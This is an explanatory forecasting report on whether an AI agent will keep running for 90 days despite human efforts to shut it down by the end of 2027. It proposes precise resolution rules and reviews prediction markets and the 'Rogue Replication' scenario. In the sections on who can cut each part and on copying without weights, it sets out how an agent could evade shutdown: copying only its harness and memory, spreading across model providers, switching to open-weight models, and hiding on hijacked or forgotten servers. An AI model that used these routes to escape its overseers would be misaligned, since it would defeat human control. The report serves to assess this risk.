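# Forecasting whether AI agents will run beyond human power to shut them down before 2028

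## What keeps an AI agent running and who can stop it

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works towards a goal in many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer queries and make purchases. An agent normally stops when somebody closes a program or an account. Since 2023 researchers have studied the possibility of uncontrolled agents, which would keep running although no person or organisation directs them or can readily stop them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed case as of June 2026, according to *Signals in the Noise*, their study of how outsiders might detect such agents. This report estimates how likely it is that an uncontrolled agent will exist by 31 December 2027 and that people will have tried and failed to switch it off.

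An estimate has to start with what keeps an agent running. An agent depends on several separate things, and different people can withdraw each of them.

### The parts of a running agent

An AI agent runs on a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called the weights. Whoever has the file can run the model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) worked with a model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the largest freely downloadable models at around one terabyte, the capacity of a cheap portable drive.

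A model's weights do nothing by themselves; an agent also needs a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, turns its output into actions such as running a command or sending a message, and returns the results so that the model can produce the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes this as a repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing. Developers can build the harness to require a person's approval for certain actions. Several good harnesses are open source, so no company can take them out of circulation.

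An agent also uses two kinds of text. Its instructions set the goal, and its memory stores notes and records that carry its progress from one session to the next. A copy that lost its memory would still run, but it would have to work out again which accounts it held and what it had already tried.

An AI agent needs computers for as long as it is active. Producing output from a trained model, known as inference, takes far less hardware than training does. Barnett puts the requirement at 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train a leading model and a single cluster of a few to run it. Air and colleagues ran their larger model on two GPUs that rent for $5–8 an hour together, and their smaller ones on a single GPU at $1–2 an hour. Ninety days of nonstop use would therefore cost roughly $2,200 to $4,300 for a small model and $10,800 to $17,300 for the larger one. A one-terabyte model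 needs at least thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold it, which would cost roughly $70,000 to $112,000 over the same period at the larger model's price per GPU.

An agent needs money, or access that someone else is unknowingly paying for. The sums are small compared with what ordinary online fraud brings in. But payments leave a trail. Bollinger and colleagues list unusual bills and cryptocurrency transfers among the traces an uncontrolled agent would produce.

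### Who can cut each part

Who can stop an AI agent depends mostly on where its model's weights are stored. The agent may send every request to a model on a company's servers, or it may use an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot switch off the copies.

| Part | Model on a company's servers | Open-weight model on another machine |
|---|---|---|
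| Weights | The company can stop serving the model | Nobody can recall the file |
| Harness | The user, or whoever runs the machine, can close it | The same |
| Instructions and memory | Whoever controls the storage can delete them; other copies remain | The same |
| Computers | The company controls inference; a cloud provider or owner controls the machine with the harness | A cloud provider or owner, one machine at a time |
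| Money or access | The company can close the account; a bank can block payment | A cloud provider or bank can act, unless the agent is using someone's machine unpaid |

The user has the simplest remedy, which is to close the program, cancel the agent's passwords and keys, and stop paying. An organisation can also set limits beforehand on spending, computing and the number of copies an agent may start. Reid and colleagues recommend all of these measures, but describe how they fall short when an organisation believes it has retired its agents and cannot stop the remaining copies because it does not know they are still running elsewhere.

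The company that serves the model has the most powerful single means of stopping an agent. It can close one account or change the model for every customer at once. Bollinger and colleagues call this the inference chokepoint, because the most capable models run at a small number of providers and each step of an agent's reasoning has to pass through one of them. Picking out the right account is difficult because a stray agent's use of computers would closely resemble legitimate automated traffic, a point raised in their 14 interviews with security and AI specialists. The company could instead withdraw the whole model, but that would cut off every paying customer, so it would presumably want strong evidence first.

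Cloud providers can shut down a rented machine, and network providers can block its connections. The owner of a machine can unplug it, which always stops the agent on that machine, but the owner has to know the agent is running there and want it gone. If the owner wants to keep the agent running, stopping it falls to the state, which can compel people and companies within its borders.

Stopping agents is harder across borders and platforms. Reid and colleagues find that no party has the standing to enforce a shutdown throughout the open internet, and that operators lack both a forum and clear legal cover for halting agents jointly. Governments facing a serious emergency could improvise, as they have in other fields, so these current gaps don't mean that no party could enforce a shutdown.

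Releasing a model's weights publicly removes the strongest means of shutting it down. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that download sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can run it or post it again. The developer also can't push a fix to copies that other people already have. A closed model would be in much the same position if its weights were stolen.

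Air and colleagues write that a full copy of an open-weight agent has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete. That is true of the software, but the copy still uses electricity and runs on expensive hardware in a building that somebody owns. Stopping an open-weight agent therefore requires finding the machines it runs on, rather than a single decision by one company. The difficulty depends on how many machines there are and how well the agent hides.

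### Where the idea came from

The non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in 2023 that AI developers should test for this ability. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called it autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. On their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

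- make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The agents of that year completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks. Those scores are now out of date, but the definition is still in use. It deliberately does not require a model to be able to escape its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues reasoned that a model's weights might leak or be stolen, which would put it outside that control anyway, and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful for judging the danger in that case.

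The definition's four criteria also don't require an agent to survive attempts to remove it. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's variant made this explicit, since one of its criteria was whether a model could survive on its own if no human intervened to stop it.

METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model (a detailed account of how a particular harm could come about) also covers people's attempts to shut agents down. Air and colleagues summarise it as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. For forecasting, this addition matters more than anything on the original list. An agent that earns enough to cover its running costs might well be capable of ARA, but it would not be beyond shutdown if a cloud provider could delete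 it.

AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category where it no longer delays a release. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a company would withhold a model merely because the model could replicate.

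### What has to be true at the same time

Combining the 2023 definition with the 2024 threat model, and adding a beginning, gives five conditions for an agent beyond shutdown.

1. It starts. A person launches it and lets go, or an agent doing authorised work departs from its task.
2. It obtains computers, by renting them, by receiving them from a sympathiser or by breaking in.
3. It copies itself or moves, so that switching off the first machine no longer ends it.
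4. It adapts when an account closes or a method stops working.
5. It survives removal: after people have tried in earnest, at least one working copy is left.

The same agent has to meet all five over one continuous stretch of time, so a laboratory demonstration of one step is evidence only about that step. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control in general, which they say would take several abilities working in combination, over long periods and in real environments. They add that the system must also tend to use its abilities against human control, and that people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access to do so.

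Treating the five conditions as independent, though, would understate the risk. An agent that can rent a server under a false name can probably do it again after the first provider closes the account, so meeting the second condition raises the chance of meeting the fourth. The number of attempts also matters, because if thousands of people set agents loose, the event can happen even if nearly all of those agents fail.

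*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once agents both copy themselves and change, selection will cause the copies that hide better, earn more or resist interference to crowd out the rest, until the survivors are hard to remove. This is plausible, but it requires a population that has already survived some rounds of removal. The argument is relevant to how bad things could get after a first success, but it provides little evidence about whether one will happen.

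### Copying an agent without its weights

An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. How hard this is depends on what it has to transfer.

A full copy puts the weights, the harness and the instructions on the new machine, so it does not depend on the company that made the model. The machine needs enough GPU memory to run the model, which most servers on the internet do not have. An agent built on an open-weight model can download the weights from a public site instead of uploading them, and some agents in the tests by Air and colleagues did this without being prompted.

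An agent can also copy only its harness, instructions and memory, and connect them to a model that somebody else is running. If the harness is public, the agent has very little to move. For example, the files that distinguish one agent from another in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, total roughly 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the 119 gigabytes above. Any small server can run such an agent. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it would never have to steal weights, only keep its access to one or more commercial providers. People can currently buy that access under a pseudonym.

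They conclude that weight theft is becoming a less central concern, which seems right for how an agent gets started. But to keep running, a copy without its own weights depends on the model provider, the company best able to shut it down. It could spread its requests over several providers, or switch to an open-weight model when its last account is closed, though it would then need GPUs like any full copy. After that switch, it would have the same goal and memory but a different model, so the forecast's resolution rules need to specify whether it counts as the same agent.

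An agent can copy itself more easily without its model weights, so this kind of copying will probably cause trouble first. A few companies could end it quickly if they acted together. Full copies are harder to produce, but defenders would have to find the machines running them one by one.

### The time available

On a loose reading of the question, an agent must survive reasonable efforts by those it affects to remove it. On a strict reading, it must survive a coordinated effort by major governments and companies. Both readings require it to last 90 days. If those 90 days must also end by the deadline of 31 December 2027, the attempt at removal must begin by 2 October 2027. That leaves 300 of the 390 days between 6 December 2026 and the deadline for an agent to start, find computers, spread and be noticed.

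## Stating the question so that it can be settled

Forecasters can score a prediction only if they agree afterwards on whether the event happened. That is hard here because people use "cannot be shut down" for several different situations. The broader term, "loss of control", is even vaguer. Bollinger and colleagues quote an AI policy specialist who called it "poorly defined to date", and they point out that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would cover any AI system that operates beyond its intended scope. By contrast, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reserve "strict loss of control" for events as severe and permanent as human extinction, far more than the strict reading here requires.

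A few words in a question can change the forecast enormously. Metaculus, a website where users publish probabilities for future events, ran two nearly identical questions about large language models (LLMs), the kind of model that most agents run on. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, 32 forecasters gave a 35% chance of such an attack by the end of September 2024. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses autonomously self-replicating LLMs*, 41 forecasters gave a 0.5% chance, although the deadline was three months later. The groups may have had different members and answered at different times, but that would hardly explain a seventyfold gap.

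### Five meanings of "cannot be shut down"

| Situation | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tried to stop the agent | No | No |
| Somebody tried briefly and gave up | No | No |
| Those affected tried properly and failed | Yes | No |
| Major governments and companies tried together and failed | Yes | Yes |
| People could stop it but don't, because they depend on services that would go down with it | No | No |

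An agent that nobody has tried to stop is the easiest of these to bring about. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, described an agent that moves to outside hardware and keeps running because the people paying the bill don't know it is there. But a cloud provider that found it might delete it within a minute. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Neither an agent that nobody has noticed nor one that stays up after a single complaint to a web host would settle that question.

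The loose reading therefore applies once those affected have made a proper attempt to shut the agent down and failed. The agent's survival is then evidence about the agent, and not just about how closely people were watching, though it may still be weak evidence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that whether humans are in control always depends on which humans are meant, and at what level. A company with infected servers can do little more than clean its own machines and complain to other people's providers, while a group of governments can compel those providers to act.

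The strict reading is closer to what most people imagine when they hear that an AI has escaped. It is much less likely, partly because governments are stronger and partly because they would have to want the agent gone. An agent that writes blog posts and runs small cryptocurrency scams might last for years because no government cares enough to pursue it. If an agent disabled hospitals, security services in many countries would try to shut it down. The probability of the strict event is therefore the chance that governments mount a joint effort against an agent, multiplied by the chance that the agent then survives it.

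*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where a system works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them in practice. If a hospital network could switch off an AI system but depended on it too much to risk doing so, that would be passive loss of control. Both readings of the question exclude this case, because nobody has tried to stop the system and failed.

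Any agent would stop if governments cut the electricity everywhere, so "cannot be shut down" has to mean "cannot be shut down without greater losses than people would accept". The rules have to state how large those losses are.

Under either reading, an agent could be beyond shutdown in 2027 and still depend on people to maintain it and supply its chips and power. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a more demanding condition, "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with the mines, chip factories, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years but still calls it "a pretty late milestone", while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

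### What the existing questions measure

Several public questions come near this subject, and most of them are about something other than shutdown.

The best-known question is Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, which runs until the end of 2029. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* reproduces its rules on a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. An AI system must copy itself onto at least 50 devices. At least ten must belong to someone other than the main owner, and at least one copy must have made a further copy. The rules don't say how long the copies must last, so an agent that met these conditions on a Monday and was gone by Tuesday would count.

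To resolve yes, Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of only three computers, with the AI on each one breaking into the next against the owner's will. This question, too, could have resolved yes while the owners were still able to wipe all three computers within a day.

Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* before the end of 2024 sounds closer, but an attempt needed only a plausible chance of success to qualify. The question could therefore have resolved Yes even if people switched the agent off an hour later. The evidence also had to point specifically to resistance, so an agent that survived every removal attempt only because it had left copies in many places might not have qualified.

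Other questions are about financial damage or ability. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026, which an agent could cause within hours and then stop. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) is about what a model can do, even if none ever does it outside a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute study *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had people who were sceptical about AI risk and people who were worried about it look for near-term events that would change their minds. One of the best they found was also about ability: a verdict by METR or a similar group that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown. But "avoid shutdown" could mean keeping spare accounts at several cloud providers or breaking into guarded private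 data centres, which is far harder.

The nearest match is a comment posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. The commenter predicted that by the end of the year there would be a self-replicating agent on the internet that people could not eradicate "despite our best efforts", and that hardly anyone's daily life would change. Another user objected that nobody would make a best effort against a curiosity, and suggested "some reasonable effort" instead. The commenter agreed and half-jokingly offered a new version in which people responded with hand-wringing, token efforts and useless legislation. Two short comments had turned a claim close to the strict reading into one weaker than even the loose reading.

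### The choices a question writer has to make

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes traders who predicted events correctly but still lost their bets because of how the terms were worded. The only way to prevent this is to think of the ambiguous cases beforehand.

An agent that can copy itself can probably also change itself, so the rules must settle when it stops being the same agent. Descent is a better test than identical weights. A copy belongs to the same agent if an earlier copy set it up and passed on its instructions or memory, whatever model it now runs on. A trader on Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* pointed out that if malware sends its queries to a language model in the cloud, the malware replicates but the model does not. Manifold's malware question excluded such programs by requiring the AI itself to run on several independent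 machines. In a question about shutdown, that requirement would exclude agents that copy only their harness, instructions and memory, and those agents will probably be the first to cause trouble.

It is harder to decide how much human help to allow. Under the Metaculus rules, a person may release the system on purpose, a victim may click a link, and the system may send data back to its maker. The system does not qualify if it needs a deliberate signal from an operator to go on replicating. A Manifold question on autonomous AI research is more lenient and lets a person approve, reject or slightly redirect the work at natural checkpoints. That suits a question about research but not this one, because a person whose approval the agent needs can shut it down by withholding approval. Copies that someone knowingly keeps on a server at home should not count as survivors either, because that person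 can shut them down at any time.

The question can leave out the agent's motives. Sceptics quoted by Gulf News, including the computer scientist Vishal Misra, object that the "rogue" agents of summer 2026 were carrying out instructions from people. They may well be right, but an agent that keeps working on a customer's task after the customer has tried to cancel it could be just as hard to remove as one with aims of its own.

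The amount of effort people must make to shut the agent down probably affects the answer more than any other choice. If the question asks for a "reasonable" effort, the rules need to define it, or the judges will use their own definitions. A modest test is that those affected act, learn that the agent has survived, and act again. For the strict reading, the rules have to name the participants and say how far they must go. If the agent depends on a company's model, a failed attempt to stop it doesn't show that it is beyond shutdown when the model was left available to other customers.

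The question need not depend on how much damage the agent does. The highest warning level that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose combines ineffective corrective measures with large-scale harm. A forecaster who wants to know whether people can stop an agent should treat the two separately, because a harmless agent that survived attempts to remove it would be important evidence about whether people could stop the next one.

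Nobody can prove that a network of hijacked computers, or botnet, has no human owner. In Manifold's malware question, the writer thought it practically impossible to tell an AI-owned botnet from one whose human owner had automated it with AI. Manifold's resisted-shutdown question accepted evidence that made a case about 90% certain, which seems a sensible standard, though it will miss some real cases. Uuk and colleagues warn that after the most severe incidents people may be unable to detect what happened or trace it to its source.

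The question also needs someone to decide the answer. The resisted-shutdown question relied on its author's personal judgement. Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates, be able to "replicate and survive in the wild"* depended on a public claim by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, or by one of three AI companies. One trader said the clause about Amodei was the only reason not to bet the price down to zero. Companies have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, and stronger reasons to keep quiet about losing control of one. Manifold's question on AI research has a better arrangement, with three judges whom both sides of a $1,000 bet accepted in advance.

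The last problem is a case that comes to light too late. One Manifold question about damage from agents counts only evidence that traders post before the market closes. If an agent hides, that rule biases the answer towards No, because the evidence may emerge only after the cut-off. The question still needs a deadline, or nobody could score the forecast, and a grace period of about six months seems right. The dates also need checking. The malware question was originally set to close on 1 January 2024, a year too early, and its creator corrected the date after a trader asked about it.

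### The question in full

**By 31 December 2027, will an AI agent have kept running for 90 days in spite of efforts to shut it down?**

1. *Agent.* An AI model with tools works towards a goal in many steps without a person approving each one. Copies belong to the same agent if an earlier copy set them up and passed on its instructions or memory, even if the model or harness has changed. The agent has ended if no copy is running and nothing it left in place starts one again.
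2. *Human help.* Anyone may have launched the agent, by accident or on purpose, and given it its goal. Once the 90 days have begun, nobody may direct, repair or restart it. Unwitting help, including payment, makes no difference.
3. *Survivors.* At the end of the 90 days, at least one copy is active somewhere that no person is knowingly keeping it.
4. *Effort, loose reading.* People or organisations that the agent affects, or whose services it uses, take recorded steps to end every copy they know of. They do so at least twice within 30 days, the second time after learning that the first attempt failed. The 90 days begin with the first step.
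5. *Effort, strict reading.* In addition, authorities from at least three G20 countries, including the United States or China, and at least two major AI or cloud companies carry out a joint operation to end every copy. They use every measure open to them short of cutting off services that the general public depends on. Withdrawing a commercial model from all its customers counts as a measure open to them. For this reading, the 90 days begin with the first joint action.
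6. *Deadline.* The 90 days end on or before 31 December 2027.
7. *Decision.* Three judges, named in advance and with no stake in the result, decide by majority whether it is at least 90% likely that a case meets every rule. They need technical evidence from two independent organisations and consider whatever has appeared by 30 June 2028. Otherwise the answer is No.

The three countries, two companies and 30 days are arbitrary. Different numbers would do little harm, as long as they were chosen before the event. The fifth rule adds to the fourth, so any case that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the loose one, and the strict probability cannot be higher than the loose one.

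### Five invented cases

*The hidden agent.* From March 2027 an agent runs on a forgotten university server, paying for its inference with small cryptocurrency earnings, and nobody looks for it. The answer is No on both readings because nobody tried to remove the agent in time, and it stays No if an administrator finds it in February 2028. This is uncomfortable, since an agent that nobody directed did exist. Readers who care about that possibility would need a separate forecast, and the probability may be much higher and almost impossible to check.

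*The botnet with an owner.* Suppose an AI model chooses targets, writes code and moves between servers for a network of 40,000 home computers. Police in six countries try for four months to take the network down and fail. Its owner sends new orders every week, so the answer is No on both readings because a person directs it. If police then arrest the owner and the network carries on alone, a new 90-day period could begin with the next attempt to remove it. If police never find an owner, they may be unable to tell whether one exists, and judges who need 90% certainty will probably answer No.

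*The agent that volunteers revive.* Cloud companies delete the last copy on day 40. The next morning, hobbyists restore the agent from a backup, and it is still running on day 100. The answer is again No, because the first agent ended on day 40. Anyone with a backup and an open-weight model can restart an agent at will, so if restarts counted, the question would mostly measure how persistent hobbyists are. A victim could fairly object that it makes no difference who restored the agent, and stopping people from spreading agents may be hard too. If the revived agent spreads by itself and survives a new attempt at removal, it gets its own 90 days.

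*The agent that changes models.* A company loses track of an agent that uses a commercial model. The model's provider closes the agent's account on 10 April 2027, but the agent reappears, and the provider closes three more accounts in early May. The agent then moves its instructions and memory to an open-weight model on hijacked machines. Two victims wipe their machines, but other copies are still active in August. The only government involvement is one police report. The loose answer is Yes and the strict answer is No. If the first rule had required the same weights throughout, both answers would have been No, even though the people trying to get rid of the agent had plainly failed.

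*The late alarm.* Companies start trying to remove an agent on 1 September 2027 and try again two weeks later. Governments join them on 20 October, but the agent is still running on 1 January 2028. The loose answer is Yes, because the companies' 90 days ended on 30 November. The strict answer is No, because the joint operation's 90 days don't end until 18 January, after the deadline.

### What the 90-day rule does to the deadline

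Neither reading requires the agent to be permanently unstoppable. Definitions of loss of control differ on this point. Stix and colleagues observe that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. A forecast with a near deadline can't be settled by waiting to see whether the loss is permanent, so it needs to specify how long the agent must remain beyond human power to shut it down. That period has to end by the deadline, so the loss of control would have to begin earlier.

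| Required survival | Latest start of the shutdown effort | Days left, counting from 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 December 2027 | 360 |
| 90 days | 2 October 2027 | 300 |
| 180 days | 4 July 2027 | 210 |
| 365 days | 31 December 2026 | 25 |

Ninety days is a compromise. Thirty would be too easy, since an agent could last that long merely because a provider was slow to answer its email, and a full year would all but rule out a Yes. The drawback of ninety days is that a shutdown effort must begin by 2 October 2027 to count, since 31 December is exactly 90 days later.

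If a suitable agent were equally likely to appear and meet resistance on any day, the rule would remove 90 of 390 days, or 23% of the chances. But agents are improving, so the chance is probably higher on later days. If the daily chance doubled every 180 days, the rule would remove about 38% of the total. A forecaster who takes a probability for "by the end of 2027" from a question without a survival period should cut it by something like a quarter to two-fifths to account for this rule alone.

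The strict reading leaves less time for a Yes, because governments are unlikely to be the first to act. If they step in only after companies have been failing for 60 days, the companies must have started trying to shut the agent down by 3 August 2027, which is 240 days after 6 December 2026. An agent that first causes trouble in the autumn could still produce a Yes on the loose reading if its victims moved quickly, but it would almost certainly come too late for the strict one.

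## Forecasts already made and how they have fared

The seven rules above are new, so no published forecast uses them. But several people and forecasting sites have given dates or probabilities for similar events, and some of those dates have passed.

| Source | Event | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | First model capable of self-replication | 2 | 5 November 2026 | Laboratory cases |
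| Metaculus, later in 2025 | The same | 3 | 13 May 2026 | Laboratory cases |
| Manifold, April 2025 | AI copies itself to 50 devices on the open internet before 2030 | 18 | 82% | No confirmed case |
| Manifold | AI spreads through malware before 2025 | 108 | Deadline end of 2024 | Resolved No |
| Manifold | AI known to have resisted shutdown | 36 | Deadline end of 2024 | Resolved No |
| LessWrong comment, August 2026 | Self-replicating agent that people cannot eradicate | 1 | End of 2026 | 25 days left |
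| Reply to that comment | The same | 1 | July 2027 | Open |
| Another reply | Such an agent already exists | 1 | 30% | Nobody can check |

The Metaculus date for AI self-replication rested on very few forecasts, and it moved by almost six months between a snapshot with two forecasters and one with three. By comparison, about 1,700 people had forecast on Metaculus by June 2026 when a "weakly general" AI would arrive. The self-replication date may still have been roughly right. Pan and colleagues reported self-replication in 2025, and in 2026 Air and colleagues reported agents that broke into the machines they copied themselves to. Whether the forecast was early or late depends on how demanding a test of self-replication one accepts.

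Manifold's market was at 82% in both January 2025, with 17 traders, and April, with 18. If the risk was constant over the five years to 2030, that implies roughly 29% a year. Someone who still believed that on 6 December 2026 would give the event a 31% chance by the end of 2027, and the cut of a quarter to two-fifths for the 90-day rule would reduce this to 19–23%. That figure still assumes nobody manages to remove the copies, which is the hard part of the question. It isn't a strict upper limit, because the loose reading doesn't need 50 devices, but it is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

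The two questions that resolved No show that nobody produced convincing evidence of either event by the end of 2024. We can infer much less about the traders' skill, because the questions would have resolved No whether the market stood at 30% or 1%. The questions also concern the agents of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

Only the LessWrong forecasts concern removal itself. To satisfy the 90-day rule by the end of 2026, an agent would need to have resisted removal since 2 October. The 30% is a different kind of claim because the commenter was guessing at something nobody had seen, and thought such an agent would be small. Even if the guess is correct, the answer would still be No, as with the hidden agent above.

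Commenters in the same thread also disagreed about whether a stray AI could find hardware to run on. The one who chose July 2027 expected a worm that runs on idle, badly secured GPUs, which universities have plenty of. Another user replied that if such hardware could run a useful agent, professional criminals would take it first and leave none for a stray AI. The first answered that one of those criminals would eventually build the worm and release it. Both could be right, in which case the first such agent would initially belong to a criminal.

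### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The most detailed dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable models named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. *AI 2027* gives uncontrolled agents only a small role. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant by the forecasting blogger Alvin Ånestrand (2025), branches off in mid-2026 and focuses on such agents.

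In this version, a company in early 2026 develops the first model able to copy itself across cloud services without human oversight. Little happens until about six months later, when somebody releases the weights of a comparably capable model. Some people run it carelessly, and others send it out on purpose with a mission, instructions to replicate and some starting cryptocurrency. Most of these agents have orders to earn money, legally or not, and they spend most of it on computing power for more copies. Their numbers grow exponentially for several months before governments organise a response.

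In Ånestrand's forecast, about 100,000 instances are running by November 2026. Of these, 70% earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. The money-makers dominate because they start with more resources and focus almost entirely on making money. Many still send income to whoever launched them, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because that person no longer controls them. They would also count as rogue under the rules set out above, provided nobody gave them new orders.

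In the scenario, governments try to stop the uncontrolled agents. They go after the most harmful ones first and shut many down, but removing every copy would mean closing most of the world's data centres, which they won't do. In early 2027 China steals Agent-2, both superpowers deploy it for cyberwarfare, and its weights leak. The population of uncontrolled agents reaches about a million by April and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. In a later comment, Ånestrand put the limit at a few million because Agent-2 needs so much hardware. In October 2027 the much more capable Agent-4 also escapes, and the United States and China begin to cooperate on secure hardware that denies uncontrolled agents the computers they need.

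If events had followed this course, the loose answer would probably be Yes already.

### Which assumption failed

Nobody has found 100,000 uncontrolled agents, and Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of June 2026. A population that large is unlikely to go unnoticed, though a handful of agents could. Ånestrand did not expect it to be hidden either. In an earlier post, *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, he described a scenario in which the first uncontrolled AIs are relatively unsophisticated and widely known, the public panics, and government teams hunt them.

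The early steps of Ånestrand's forecast have held up fairly well. In February and March 2026, METR studied whether coding agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to a Meetup notice for a talk by METR's Thomas Broadley, the study concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have avoided detection indefinitely. This is close to the ability Ånestrand forecast for early 2026, except that the agents could not stay hidden indefinitely, the part that matters most for shutdown. Open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones by a few months, as he assumed.

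The assumption that most likely failed is that agents could pay for their own growth. For their numbers to rise, each agent must on average set up more than one lasting copy before someone removes it or its money runs out. At the rental prices in Air and colleagues' tests, 100,000 agents with two GPUs each would need $360–576 million every 30 days. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025, or about $1.7 billion per 30 days. To keep running, the agents would have had to bring in an amount equal to between a fifth and a third of those losses. Smaller models, shared GPUs, state funding and hijacked machines would all reduce the amount they had to earn, perhaps by a lot, but agents that must also pay for growth would still need a very large income within months of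 their release.

A single anecdote points the same way. On 31 July 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord received an email from an agent on iLands, a platform where several hundred agents have to earn tokens to keep running. After 12 days the agent had written three articles, collected 22 likes and earned nothing, and it had enough tokens left for about a month. The platform is an artificial economy, and an agent willing to commit fraud might earn more. Still, launching an agent with a budget is clearly much easier than launching one that makes a profit.

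Alternatively, the scenario may be running late. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in that scenario. Slowing Ånestrand's timeline to the same pace from April 2025 puts the first wave around March 2027 and the 100,000 around the end of September. A wave in March would leave plenty of time for the question to resolve Yes on the loose reading. The absence of the 100,000 is therefore good evidence against explosive growth in 2026, but only moderate evidence against a first survivor in 2027, which requires one successful lineage but not explosive growth.

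### Dates for AI progress in general

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have since moved their dates both later and earlier. Their main milestone is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median, the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Scott Alexander, another co-author, gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

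An agent could survive removal without being able to replace every engineer at an AI company, and a system that could replace them might never leave the company's servers. The update's estimates of how fast agents are improving are more useful. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Kokotajlo estimates that it doubles every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5. At those rates, it would grow to seven to nine times its current length over the 390 days to the end of 2027. Agents trying to survive in late 2027 would then have abilities that nobody has yet tested, so the record of 2026 would be a poor guide to them.

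### What expert panels have said

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). The published highlights of its May–June 2026 survey cover several kinds of harm but include no question about an agent that people cannot switch off.

The closest forecast concerns an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about 16% by that year. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and in either case people might well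 switch the system off the same day. An agent could also survive attempts to remove it without doing that much harm, so the 16% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the chance that an agent will survive removal.

People who work in national security sound more worried about control itself. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports on a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran from April to July 2026. Respondents were very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and more than half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they would accept. But ten years is much longer than 390 days, and "outside human control" could cover anything from an unsupervised drone to an agent that no government can remove.

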